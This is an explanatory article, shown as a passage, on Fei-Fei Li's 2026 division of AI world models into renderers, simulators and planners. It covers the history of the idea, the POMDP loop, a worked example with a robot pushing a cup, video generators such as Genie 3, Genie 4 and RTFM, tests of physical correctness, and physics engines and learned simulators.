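# Fei-Fei Li's division of world models into renderers, simulators and planners

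## The essay and the loop of action, state and observation

A world model is an AI system that represents an environment and predicts how it looks or changes, often in response to actions. Some world models generate video or playable game scenes. Others give robots and self-driving cars environments to practise in, or help a robot decide what to do next. On 3 June 2026, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her company World Labs published an essay that sorts world models by what they output. In this division, a renderer outputs images, a simulator outputs the state of the world, and a planner outputs actions.

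Li, who works at Stanford University, earlier built ImageNet, the first large dataset for training and comparing computer-vision systems. She founded World Labs in early 2024 with Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall, according to her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*. Their aim was spatial intelligence, by which she means the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. The new essay, World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), is written in the first person, as Li, though the company's own list of publications, *Research & Insights*, credits it to the "World Labs team". Besides dividing world models into three kinds, it claims that simulators matter most and that the three kinds are merging into one. World Labs has a commercial interest in both claims, since it sells Marble, a generator of 3D scenes, and the chip maker AMD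 has agreed to buy the company for $8.2 billion in shares (Lilly, 2026, *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*).

Li set out to clear up confusion over the term "world model". She writes that researchers in computer vision, robotics, reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) and generative AI all claim to be building world models, but each field means something different by the term. She gives three examples. A video model may produce gorgeous flames that no real fire could produce. A language model may improvise a game played by typing. A physics engine, hand-written software that computes motion from the laws of mechanics, may simulate combustion faithfully. People call all three world models, but only the physics engine would help an engineer test a sprinkler system.

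Others had made the same complaint. Three months earlier, Hawke (2026) had called the term overloaded and asked for a better taxonomy in *On the Origin of Species (of World Models)*, published by the world-model company Odyssey. Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start his own company, called "world model" a buzzword in an interview quoted in the Associated Press article *'Godmother of AI' and tech entrepreneurs draw investors* (2026). He wants to reserve the term for something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its actions. This usage is narrower than Li's because it would exclude video models that don't respond to actions.

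### The term before 2026

The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thinking consists in running a "small-scale model" of outside events. The thinker translates an event into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. An engineer can therefore work out whether a bridge will bear a train without building bridges and driving trains over them. An animal that carries such a model of the world and its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise.

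One of Craik's examples of a model is Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies so that their sum follows the height of the tide. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but it has what Craik called the same relation-structure as the tide, meaning that it works the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. He added that every model must break down somewhere, because it is a different thing from what it imitates. Craik was thus already separating how a model looks from how it works in 1943. Li's division depends on the same distinction, and under it Kelvin's machine would be useless as a renderer but rather good as a simulator.

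Early AI researchers built such models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that answered questions about a toy world of blocks, such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Hand-built models failed in more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model".

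Around the same time, other researchers began using neural networks to learn the model from experience. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, lists such papers going back to 1981. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the modern concept to two 1990 papers, one by Richard Sutton, whose system was called Dyna, and one by Schmidhuber. Neither paper cites the other, and they use different terms. In both, an agent learns a model of its environment and then improves its behaviour on simulated experience instead of waiting for real experience to accumulate. Given the earlier papers on Schmidhuber's list, several lines of work seem to have converged in 1990 rather than begun then.

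A robotics paper from those years, *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* by Thrun, Moller and Linden, shows the mechanism clearly. They trained a network to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. After every real action, they compared the prediction with what had happened and adjusted the network a little. To plan, they chained several copies of the network, four in the robot task, and fed each predicted state into the next copy. The chain predicted the rewards of a whole sequence of actions. They then adjusted the actions, step by step, in the direction that raised those rewards, carried out the first action, and started over.

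They tried this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a rolling ball. The planning arm cut across the ball's path, whereas an arm that only shortens its distance to the ball at each moment trails behind it. The researchers then changed the goal so that the arm had to come down on the ball from above. It did so although they had not retrained the networks, which shows that a model of how the world responds can serve goals nobody had in mind during training.

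In this older work, the world model is the network that predicts, and planning uses it. Thrun and colleagues explicitly separated the two when they wrote, "Planning needs a world model." Li's division is looser because it also counts the system that chooses actions as a world model. LeCun's definition is closer to the 1990 usage.

Li had used the term differently seven months earlier in *From Words to Worlds*, which named three capabilities that a world model must have. It must be generative, producing worlds that are consistent in appearance, geometry and physics. It must be multimodal, accepting text, images, video, gestures or actions as input. And it must be interactive, producing the next state of the world when given an action. Li also wanted such a model to be able to output an explicit state, and thought it might one day predict the next action as well. These requirements describe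 a single, very capable system, and few existing systems would meet them. A conventional physics engine doesn't accept photographs, for example, and an ordinary video model doesn't output an explicit state. The June 2026 essay drops these requirements and classifies existing systems by which part of a world model's job each one does.

### State, observation and action

World Labs bases its division on a loop that reinforcement learning textbooks have used for decades. An agent, which may be a person, a robot or a program, takes an action that changes the state of the world. The agent then receives an observation rather than the state itself, and the observation informs its next action.

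State here, as in physics and robotics, means a complete description of the world at one moment, including every object, position, velocity and property. An observation is the partial view that reaches the agent, such as a camera image or a sensor reading. An action is what the agent does, such as closing a gripper or turning a wheel.

An observation can leave out part of the state. A single photograph of a rolling ball shows where the ball is but not how fast it is moving, so an agent cannot tell from the photograph alone where to reach. Thrun and colleagues met this problem and gave their network a memory of earlier inputs so that it could predict the ball's movement. Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, treated the general case of an agent that cannot work out its best action from its current input alone. In one experiment, a controller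 had to balance a pole on a cart without information about speeds. Before learning, the pole stayed up for about 25 time steps on average; within a few hundred trials, some attempts lasted more than 1,000. Those best results came when the equations of motion replaced the learned model. A hand-written physics model and a trained network could play the same role in the loop, which is one reason Li can put such different software under one heading.

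The mathematical name for the loop is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought methods for such problems over from operations research, and theirs became the standard treatment in AI. Two functions carry most of the content:

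- The transition model, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the world ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- The observation model, O(o | s), gives the probability of receiving observation o when the world is in state s.

In *Partial Observability*, Sutton and Barto let the observation depend on the action as well, which matters when, for example, an agent can choose where to point its camera. A full POMDP also contains a reward, which scores how good each outcome is, and usually a discount, which makes later rewards count for less. In Li's description of a planner, the goal takes the place of the reward.

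Since the agent cannot see the state, the best it can do is to hold a belief b, meaning a probability for every state the world might be in. It revises the belief after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right predicts the new state by combining the results the action would have had from every state the world may have been in. The factor O(o | s′) then corrects the prediction, raising the probability of states that would readily have produced the observation and lowering the rest. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so one still has to divide by the total to make the probabilities add up to one. The new belief is the starting point for the next round.

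World Labs describes its three kinds of world model as different projections of this loop, each outputting a different part of it, but gives no further mathematical detail. The Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) adds that detail in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*. In the team's interpretation, the simulator approximates the transition model, the renderer approximates the observation model, and the planner weighs the futures that follow from the current belief and picks an action. The team treats these as roles that work together, so a planner can query the simulator about what an action would do and use the renderer to anticipate what the agent would then see.

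The match is looser for renderers than it first appears. An observation model starts from a state. The renderers in Li's essay start from a text prompt or from a user's actions, and nobody hands them a state. Such a system has to get from an action straight to an image, so its output corresponds to the transition model and the observation model combined:

P(o | b, a) = Σₛ′ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

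This is the probability of seeing o after doing a, taken over all the states that could result. The belief update divides by this probability.

### A worked example: pushing a cup

An example with invented numbers shows how the three outputs differ. A robot pushes an upright cup, and the push knocks it over with probability 0.3. The robot's camera is imperfect, so the image shows an upright cup with probability 0.9 if the cup is still standing and 0.2 if it has fallen, perhaps because it has rolled end-on to the lens. The state in this example is only whether the cup is standing or fallen, though a real state would include the cup's position, weight and much else.

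Multiplying the probabilities gives four possible outcomes:

| | Image looks upright | Image looks fallen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup stands | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Cup has fallen | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The simulator's output is the right-hand column, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the cup is standing and 0.30 that it has fallen. The renderer's output is the bottom row. A perfect renderer generating the camera's view after the push would produce an upright-looking cup 69 times in 100.

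The bottom row does not determine the right-hand column. A cup that never fell would produce the same mix of pictures if the camera gave a correct image only 69 per cent of the time. A renderer can therefore match the images exactly without establishing what happened to the cup.

Now the robot looks, and the image shows an upright cup. Only the outcomes in the "looks upright" column remain possible, so the belief that the cup stands rises from 0.70 to 0.63 / 0.69, or about 0.91. The planner can choose between two grasps. A grasp from the top works with probability 0.9 if the cup stands and 0.1 if it has fallen. A low grasp from the side works with probability 0.7 either way. With the updated belief, the top grasp succeeds with probability 0.91 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.1, or about 0.83. This is higher than the low grasp's 0.70, so the planner outputs the top grasp.

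If the image had shown a fallen cup, the belief in "standing" would have dropped to 0.07 / 0.31, or 0.23. The top grasp would then be worth 0.28 and the low grasp still 0.70, so the low grasp would be the better choice. The two grasps are equally good when the belief is 0.75.

Suppose instead that the robot must act without looking. The low grasp is then the better choice, because it works with probability 0.70, while the top grasp works with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. A planner that assumed the likeliest state, a standing cup, would wrongly choose the top grasp. The Shanghai team makes the general point that a rational planner should weigh the whole belief and not only the most likely course of events. It adds that actions can be worth taking for the information they bring. In this example, looking before choosing a grasp raises the probability of success from 0.70 to 0.79.

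Any error in the simulator also carries over to the planner. If the true probability of the push knocking the cup over were above 0.6, the low grasp would be the better choice even after an image in which the cup looks upright, but a planner using 0.3 would still reach from the top.

### The three kinds compared

World Labs also uses a cup as an example, suggesting that a model that truly understood one could render it, simulate pushing it and plan how to grasp it. For current systems, the essay gives each kind its own users and its own test of quality. People watch a renderer's output, so it is judged by how convincing it looks. Both people and programs work with a simulator's output, so its geometry has to hold up under inspection and its motion has to follow Newton's laws. In an interview two months later, Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026),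 Li said that a renderer might produce a beautiful picture of a new hospital wing without showing whether the structure is sound, whereas engineers would use a simulator to test a bridge design under wind.

The essay names no single standard for planners. But Li objects that almost all robot demonstrations of the past two years took place in tightly controlled laboratories, with few kinds of objects and short tasks. This implies that planners should be judged by whether they succeed at their tasks in ordinary, changing surroundings.

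Of Li's opening examples, the video model with its impossible flames is a renderer and the physics engine is a simulator. The language model that improvises a game is harder to place, and the essay does not return to it. Its output tells players what they would see, which makes it a kind of observation, but it consists of words, and Li defines a renderer's output as pixels.

| Kind | Input | Output | User | Measure of quality |
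|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | A text prompt, an image or a user's actions | Observations: images or video | People who watch or play | Visual fidelity |
| Simulator | Text, images, video or a sketch of a space; for a changing world, a state and an action | State: geometry, physical properties, motion | Architects, designers, filmmakers and game developers; robot controllers, learning agents and self-driving cars | Geometry that survives inspection and behaviour that follows physical law |
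| Planner | An observation and a goal | Actions | A robot or other agent | Success at the task in real surroundings |

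## Renderers: models that output what a viewer would see

A renderer succeeds if its images look right, whatever lies behind them. The World Labs essay gives the example of a video model's drone shot of a city, in which the buildings look flawless from above but would fall apart if anyone tried to drive through the streets.

In computer graphics, "renderer" has long meant a program that draws a 3D scene someone has already built from polygons, materials and lights. Li's renderers produce images without such a scene. Some generate a whole video clip from a text prompt. Others, including the essay's two named examples, Google's Genie 3 and World Labs' RTFM, generate each frame in response to what the user has just done.

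### How a prompt becomes a clip

Current video generators are mostly diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it gradually until a picture is left. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the announcement of a model that generates images, video and 3D scenes, names a widely used variety called rectified flow, which is also the easiest to write down. Training repeats four steps over a very large collection of clips:

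1. A separate network compresses a real clip into a much smaller block of numbers, x, to save computing.
2. The training program draws a block of random noise of the same size, ε, picks a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two: xₜ = (1 − t)x + tε.
3. The main network receives the mixture, the value of t and a text description of the clip. From these it predicts ε − x, the direction that leads from the clip to the noise.
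4. The program computes the squared error of this prediction and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it.

To generate a video, the program starts with pure noise at t = 1 and works back to t = 0. At each step, it gets a direction from the network and moves a small distance in the opposite direction. A decoder then expands the resulting numbers into video.

For example, suppose one entry of the compressed clip is 0.8 and its noise is −0.4. Halfway between them, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2, and the correct direction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Going back by half a unit of t gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8, the original value. But the network receives only the 0.2, which many other pairs of clip and noise could also have produced. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the directions for all these pairs, weighted by how likely each pair is. One big step would therefore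 produce a blur of many possible clips. Small steps lead to one of them, and different starting noise leads to a different clip for the same prompt.

The training error contains no term for mass, force or depth, so the network learns about them only as far as they help it predict what videos look like.

Text is also an imprecise way to steer a camera. World Labs compared Atlas, which accepts exact camera positions, with five video models that it considered among the best in September 2026. Human raters saw pairs of clips and chose the one that better followed a planned camera path. They preferred Atlas to MiniMax H3 in 75 per cent of votes, to Gemini Omni Flash in 81, to Happy Horse 1.1 in 86, to FLUX 3 in 93 and to Seedance 2.5 in 94. Atlas received the path as coordinates and the others received it in words, so the test mostly shows the value of a camera input. It doesn't rank the models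 by image quality.

### How an interactive renderer makes each frame

A generator that works on all the frames of a clip together cannot respond to a user halfway through. Interactive renderers are autoregressive instead, meaning that they produce one frame at a time and feed each finished frame back in as input for the next. If oₜ is the frame at time t and aₜ the user's input, the network has to sample from

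P(oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁, a₁, …, aₜ)

This is the combined observation and transition model from the previous section, with the history of frames and actions replacing the belief b.

Google DeepMind released Genie 3 in August 2025. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that the system turns a text prompt into a world that a user can walk or fly through at 24 frames per second and a resolution of 720p. The user can also change the scene while it runs by typing an event, such as a change of weather or a new character. The system has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame, and in that time it has to process the latest key press and consult a growing history. If the user returns to a spot after a minute, the relevant frames are more than 1,400 back. Small inaccuracies feed into later frames and accumulate, which is why Parker-Holder and Fruchter consider generating a world frame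 by frame harder than generating an entire video at once.

RTFM, short for Real-Time Frame Model, handles the growing history differently. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) estimates that an interactive 4K stream at 60 frames per second, made in the ordinary way, would require more than 100,000 tokens (the units a transformer network processes) every second. An hour of it would mean well over 100 million tokens to look back on. RTFM avoids this by storing each frame with a pose, meaning the position and direction of the camera. A new frame then takes four steps:

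1. The user moves, which gives the pose of the frame to be made.
2. The system retrieves stored frames whose poses are nearby and ignores the rest.
3. The network converts these frames into internal activations.
4. It generates the new frame by diffusion while reading from those activations.

The computation needed for each frame therefore depends on how many neighbours the system retrieves, not on how long the user has been exploring. RTFM can run on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. It is also more limited than Genie 3 in that its user can move only the camera. World Labs left moving scenes and worlds that users can change for later versions.

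Both systems have successors. World Labs' *Frameboy*, a demonstration released on 5 November 2026, streams up to 15 frames per second from a fast variant of Atlas. RTFM mainly filled in views between existing photographs, whereas Atlas can build a scene from one image or a caption. Atlas is also much larger, and World Labs admits that running it on cloud servers is "not cheap compared to local rendering methods".

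Genie 4 followed Genie 3 on 27 October 2026. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) list the main additions as sound, better physics, more natural human motion and steering by Google's Gemini models. The steering is the largest departure from plain frame-by-frame generation. According to 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), Genie 4 generates picture and sound together while a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, plans what should happen next. The article's example is a stove catching fire in a kitchen, after which smoke should appear, the sprinklers should start and people should react. Such a chain of causes is hard to sustain with a frame generator alone.

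### No explicit 3D, but some knowledge of it

Li writes that a renderer "carries no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure". Neither RTFM nor Genie 3 builds a mesh, a point cloud or any other 3D object that a program could measure, but they may still have learned something about 3D implicitly. Eight months before Li's essay, World Labs described RTFM as a learned renderer whose activations "implicitly represent the world". RTFM's camera poses also build in a weak assumption that the world has three dimensions.

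Long videos push a renderer towards such implicit knowledge of the state, although only of the parts that eventually show, and only for the sorts of scene in its training data. The earlier cup example shows why. A renderer could match single photographs by assuming a cup that never falls and a camera that is right 69 per cent of the time. This shortcut fails with two photographs and independent camera errors. The true probability that both look upright is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2², or about 0.58, but the shortcut gives 0.69², or about 0.48. A network that gets pairs of images right must carry something from the first frame to the second that works like a record of whether the cup fell.

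Researchers test for this with probes. They leave the trained network unchanged, record its internal activations, and train a second, very simple network to read some property, such as depth, from them. If the simple network succeeds on new images, the information must have been present in an accessible form. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) applied this method to the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had learned from flat images without depth labels. A linear probe could recover the depth of the scene even early in the denoising, when a person would still see mostly noise. Because a probe shows only that information is present, and the network might not use it, the researchers also altered the activations that encoded the layout. The generated image changed accordingly, which is evidence that the network does use this information.

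Zixuan Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to video in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, using shallow networks to estimate several 3D properties from video models' activations. The best video generators did well without any 3D training data, and in some comparisons their activations were more informative than those of large models built for 3D tasks. These results would refute Li's sentence if it meant that renderers have no 3D knowledge, but it still holds as a statement about what renderers output.

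The difference is still large for anyone who wants to use the geometry, because a probe returns an estimate for one set of frames, and nothing forces the estimates from different frames to agree on a single room. The Shanghai AI Laboratory team makes the related objection in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* that Li's division classifies ways of decoding an internal representation but leaves the representation itself undefined. On this view, "renderer" describes how a network is decoded, and the same network with another output might not be a renderer.

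Atlas partly supports this. It shows that one network can produce both frames and geometry, but World Labs trained it on depth maps as well as images, so it cannot show what a network learns from video alone. Across seven test collections, the 3D points it predicted had an average relative error of about 2.5 per cent, against 2.9 per cent for the best of five specialised reconstruction models, although one of the five did better than Atlas on one collection.

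### Physical correctness

A video can be consistent in 3D and still show a ball bouncing higher than the point it fell from. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether generated motion obeys physical laws. They trained diffusion models from scratch on videos of simple shapes that followed the laws of mechanics exactly. The shapes glided at constant speed, collided or fell along a parabola. Given the first few frames, which were enough to determine the speed, each model had to generate the rest. Because the researchers had computed the motion themselves, they could measure the error exactly.

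They varied how the test differed from the training data:

- **Familiar range.** When sizes and speeds lay within the range of the training videos, the predictions were almost perfect, and they improved with more data and larger models.
- **New combinations.** In a richer setting with eight kinds of object, the models met groupings they had not seen together. As the training set grew from 6 groupings to 60, the share of test videos that people judged physically abnormal fell from 67 per cent to 10.
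- **Unfamiliar range.** When the speeds or sizes lay outside the training range, the models failed, and neither more data nor larger models helped much.

A model facing an unfamiliar case tended to copy the closest training example, giving most weight to colour, followed by size, speed and shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, for instance, a model could turn a red square into a ball within a few frames. The models had evidently not learned a law of motion, since that would have carried over to new speeds.

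These were small models trained on toy videos, and commercial generators are trained on far more data. Wider data helped the models with new combinations, which may explain why commercial generators are so convincing, since most users ask for familiar things in new arrangements. An engineer is more likely to ask about an unusual load or speed, and wider data did not help with cases like that.

In tests against real footage, how real a model's videos looked was, at that point, nearly unrelated to how correctly things moved in them. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 physical events, including falling, pouring and colliding objects, twice each from three angles. Models received the beginning of each event and had to generate the next five seconds. The researchers compared where, when and how much things moved in the generated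 and real videos, on a scale where 100 is the agreement between two real takes of the same event. The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones in a separate test.

Scores then rose quickly. Within months, Sand AI reported that its model MAGI-1 scored 56 when given several frames of video, but only about 30 when given a single image. We would expect this gap if part of the difficulty is missing state, since a still image doesn't show how fast things are moving. Generators have improved a great deal since, so these figures don't represent the level of late 2026.

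In a more recent review, *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing examined 200 papers published up to June 2026. They list faults that persist in generative world models: objects that appear or vanish without cause, geometry that drifts, collisions that look wrong, and identical actions that have different results at different times. Their explanation, which agrees with the toy experiment, is that the models are "conditional-distribution samplers" that draw a likely continuation from patterns in the training data and do not calculate what would happen. Physics was a main contribution of only 17 per cent of the papers reviewed, compared with 62.5 per cent for controllability. Wang and colleagues point out that such counts measure researchers' attention and not how well the systems work, but the counts do suggest where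 progress has been concentrated.

### Leaving a place and coming back

An interactive renderer has to keep a place the same while nobody is looking at it. In late 2024, renderers could hardly do this. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, describes Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft that generated each frame from the one before. Anyone who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, and then back, found a new world. A frame of sky showed none of the landscape, so the next frames had nothing to be consistent with.

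Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that Genie 3 extended the time a generated world stays largely consistent to several minutes, and that its visual memory reaches back about one minute. In their demonstration, trees beside a Greek temple look the same each time they come back into view over 40 seconds. They call this consistency emergent, meaning that the model produces it without being given a 3D scene.

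| System | Date | What the user controls | How long the world lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | Late 2024 | Movement | Until the user looks at the sky or the ground |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Movement, events by text | A few minutes, with about one minute of visual memory |
| RTFM | October 2025 | Camera only | No fixed limit, but nothing in the scene moves |
| Odyssey-2 Pro | January 2026 | Events by text | Minutes |
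| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Movement, camera, events by text | Around a minute |

Odyssey's entry comes from eWeek's *World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment*, which gives its frame rate as 22 per second. Genie 4's time limit looks like a step back, though sources disagree about its length. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, gives around a minute of continuous interaction, whereas 虎嗅网 cites a report in The Verge of up to two minutes, twice the limit of the public version of Genie 3. The research and public versions of Genie 3 evidently had different limits. A time limit also depends on how much computing the developer is willing to pay for, so it is a poor measure of memory.

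Google DeepMind acknowledges that details and objects in Genie 4 can still shift or drift, more noticeably in long sessions, after several complicated edits or when the user moves around the scene. The claim that RTFM's world "will never be forgotten" concerns an easier problem, because old frames remain valid if nothing moves. If a dog wanders off while the user is looking away, the stored frame of the dog is out of date, and the renderer has to predict where the dog would be by now.

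### Pictures for sale, buildings and robots

Li calls renderers by far the most commercially mature of the three kinds. Text-to-video products are spreading among consumers and companies, and she notes that Google's image generator Nano Banana has made images of this quality available to potentially hundreds of millions of people. Her description fits images and video clips better than interactive worlds. Google's *Project Genie* first offered Genie 3 to adults in the United States who subscribed to its AI Ultra plan, and Genie 4 also started with subscribers.

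She also writes that the output of renderers "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot". The argument is strong for buildings, because an architect needs lengths, loads and materials, and a picture contains none of them. A renderer also can't be relied on to copy an existing site, since Google DeepMind lists accurately representing real places among the things Genie 4 cannot yet do. Very few systems offer a way around these limits. Of the 163 papers in the Beijing survey that present a working system, whether a renderer or another sort of model, only 6 describe one that lets a program query the state of objects or their physical parameters while the model runs.

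The case for renderers is weaker for robots. A learning agent needs to find out what its actions cause, and a renderer that responds to actions can partly show this. Google DeepMind placed SIMA, an agent for virtual 3D worlds, in worlds generated by Genie 3 and gave it goals. SIMA sent movement commands, and Genie 3 generated the results without access to the goals. The test showed that the two systems can work together over longer sequences of actions. It covered navigation but not object handling, and it did not measure whether practice in those worlds improved SIMA's performance elsewhere.

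An early robotics experiment with Genie 4 provides even less evidence about motor control. A Gemini model writes a detailed plan, and Genie 4 receives its steps as text captions while it renders. A caption such as "pick up the cup" describes a successful action, whereas a real gripper might miss. World Labs has used Atlas more cautiously. It reconstructed two large spaces in 3D, each from 24 frames of phone video, and then generated the colour and depth images that a robot's cameras would record while moving through them. Here the renderer supplies the robot's view, supported by explicit geometry.

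The best evidence that rendered video can train robots comes from *DreamGen* (2025), by Jang, Ye and colleagues. They adapted a video generator using recordings of their robot. Given a starting image and an instruction, the generator then produced videos of the robot carrying out the task. These videos contain no motor commands, so another network used successive frames to estimate which actions would have produced the movement. Finally, they trained the robot's controller on the videos and the estimated actions.

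A humanoid robot learned 22 new behaviours in this way, although people had used remote control to show it only one task, picking up and putting down objects in a single room. Its success rate at new behaviours rose from 11 to 43 per cent in that room, and from zero to 28.5 per cent in places it had never been. It still failed too often to be ready for work, and the method needed real recordings to teach the generator how this robot moves. But the generated videos contained usable information about how to act, even though the model that made them had no explicit geometry or physics.

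## Simulators: models that output the state of the world

A robot that learns from rendered video has to work out where things are and how they move. A simulator supplies this information directly. World Labs defines a simulator's output as a "geometrically, physically or dynamically faithful representation" of the world that both people and computer programs can compute on. Li requires sound geometry, Newtonian physics and dynamics that unfold as they would in the world.

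For a cup on a table, sound geometry means that the cup has a closed bottom and rests on the table instead of sinking into it. Sound physics means that a push accelerates the cup by the right amount for its mass. Sound dynamics means that the whole sequence of events is correct, so that a cup pushed near the rim tips, rolls and drops off the edge. Li's definition joins the three kinds of faithfulness with "or", but her list of demands joins them with "and". An accurate 3D model of a room in which nothing moves is therefore a simulator on the looser reading, but only part of one on the stricter reading.

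Human professionals such as architects need reliable measurements from simulators. Programs such as robot controllers use simulators to practise what would be dangerous, expensive or impossible to try in reality. Programs also need features that a person at a screen can do without. Wang and colleagues list queries that return every object's position and velocity, a reset to the starting state, control over the random numbers so that a run can be repeated exactly, and a reward signal.

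### One step of a physics engine

Programs such as MuJoCo, PyBullet and NVIDIA's Isaac Sim compute motion from equations written by people. They divide time into short steps and repeat the same calculation at each one. In the earlier example of a robot pushing a cup, suppose the cup has a mass of 0.3 kilograms, the coefficient of friction between cup and table is 0.4, the robot's finger pushes sideways with a force of 1.8 newtons, and each step lasts a hundredth of a second.

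1. **Forces.** The engine adds up the forces on the cup and computes the velocity they would give it if nothing were in the way. The push adds 0.01 × 1.8 / 0.3 = 0.060 metres per second sideways, and gravity adds 0.01 × 9.8 = 0.098 downwards.
2. **Contacts.** A collision check finds that the base of the cup touches the table. The table can push the cup up but can't pull it down, so the engine looks for the smallest upward push that keeps the cup out of the wood. Here it cancels the whole downward velocity.
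3. **Friction.** Friction can be at most 0.4 times as strong as the upward push. It takes 0.4 × 0.098 = 0.039 off the sideways velocity, leaving 0.021 metres per second.
4. **New positions.** The cup moves 0.01 × 0.021 metres, or about a fifth of a millimetre. Its new position and velocity are the input to the next step.

After ten steps, the cup has moved 11.4 millimetres, compared with 10.4 in the exact solution of Newton's equations. With steps of a thousandth of a second, the engine gets 10.5 but needs ten times as much computation. In practice, traditional engines only approximately meet the formal guarantees that Wang and colleagues credit them with, such as conserving energy and momentum and never letting solid objects pass through each other. This is because time advances in steps and many engines let solids overlap slightly. But an engineer can measure the error and reduce it by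 using more computation, whereas a video generator has no setting for doing this.

Rotation works in the same way, with torques in place of forces. Suppose the cup's centre of gravity is 5 centimetres above the table, its base has a radius of 4 centimetres, and the finger pushes at a height of 8 centimetres. The cup starts to tip when

F(y − c) + μNc > Nr

F is the push, y its height, c the height of the centre of gravity, N the cup's weight, μ the coefficient of friction, and r the radius of the base. With μ at 0.4, the left side is 0.113 newton-metres and the right side is 0.118, so the cup slides upright. If μ exceeds about 0.43, the cup tips.

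The calculation is not random, but a robot usually knows the friction only roughly, so it can run the engine many times with different plausible values. If the cup tips over in 30 per cent of the runs, the robot estimates a transition probability of 0.3, the figure in the first section's example.

### Learning the next state from data

A learned simulator replaces the equations with a network trained on recordings of states, actions and the states that followed. An early example guided the ball-catching arm of Thrun and colleagues. Errors accumulate when such a network builds on its own predictions, but it can learn from recordings of anything. An engine, as Wang and colleagues point out, can simulate only what somebody has written equations for. The network can also learn a shortcut that fits the recordings but fails elsewhere.

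Some recent systems in their survey keep the equations and learn only the unknown quantities. PIN-WM treats mass, friction and elasticity as adjustable numbers. Its training penalises both the distance between the predicted and observed next states and any violation of the equations of motion for rigid bodies. OrbiSim has a core that computes positions and velocities explicitly, and a diffusion model that only draws the result. The core is differentiable, so it can compute how slightly higher friction, for example, would change the outcome. A program can use this to adjust the friction until a simulated cup slides as far as a filmed one did.

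OrbiSim fits Li's definition well. The weather model GraphCast is harder to classify. It takes hundreds of variables that describe the global atmosphere, predicts their values a short time later, and repeats this to build up a forecast. Its output is state, since a meteorologist can read the temperature or wind directly from it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* classes it as a structured scientific simulator, but not as a world model for an agent, because GraphCast doesn't choose interventions or act on its predictions. Li's definition doesn't require actions, but it does require obedience to physical law. GraphCast learned from past weather, so the evidence that it obeys physical law is the accuracy of its forecasts.

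The difficulty with Dreamer is that nobody can read its state. Dreamer compresses camera images into a latent state, a compact set of numbers, and learns how actions change these numbers. It then trains its controller on imagined sequences of latent states. According to Wang and colleagues, the third version learned stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning. The JEPA family (joint-embedding predictive architectures, championed by LeCun) also predicts an abstract representation of the future, but without reconstructing images.

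Both approaches model how the state changes, and the models that take actions as input serve as the POMDP's transition model. The Shanghai team, whose definition allows latent states, therefore counts them as simulators. Li's wording excludes them, because neither people nor most programs can compute on numbers that have meaning only inside one network. A controller trained together with Dreamer can use Dreamer's latent state, but a physics engine or a program that checks the load on a bridge cannot. Wang and colleagues add that the operator of a safety-critical system must be able to verify its state.

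Models with an unreadable state can plan faster. V-JEPA 2-AC, a JEPA model for robots, takes about 16 seconds to plan an action, while planning with generated video takes about four minutes. Such models seem to function as simulators inside an agent, although they don't produce a simulator's output.

World models written as program code are at the other extreme, because people can read them. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) starts from Li's division and describes a system that constructs such programs automatically. For each kind of task, the system begins with a few possible forms of motion. For pushing a block, three yes-or-no choices, such as whether the block keeps sliding after the pushing stops, give eight candidate forms. Short experiments determine which form to use. The system then adjusts the constants in that form until predictions over several steps match recorded motion. The result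 is a Python program that a person can inspect and correct.

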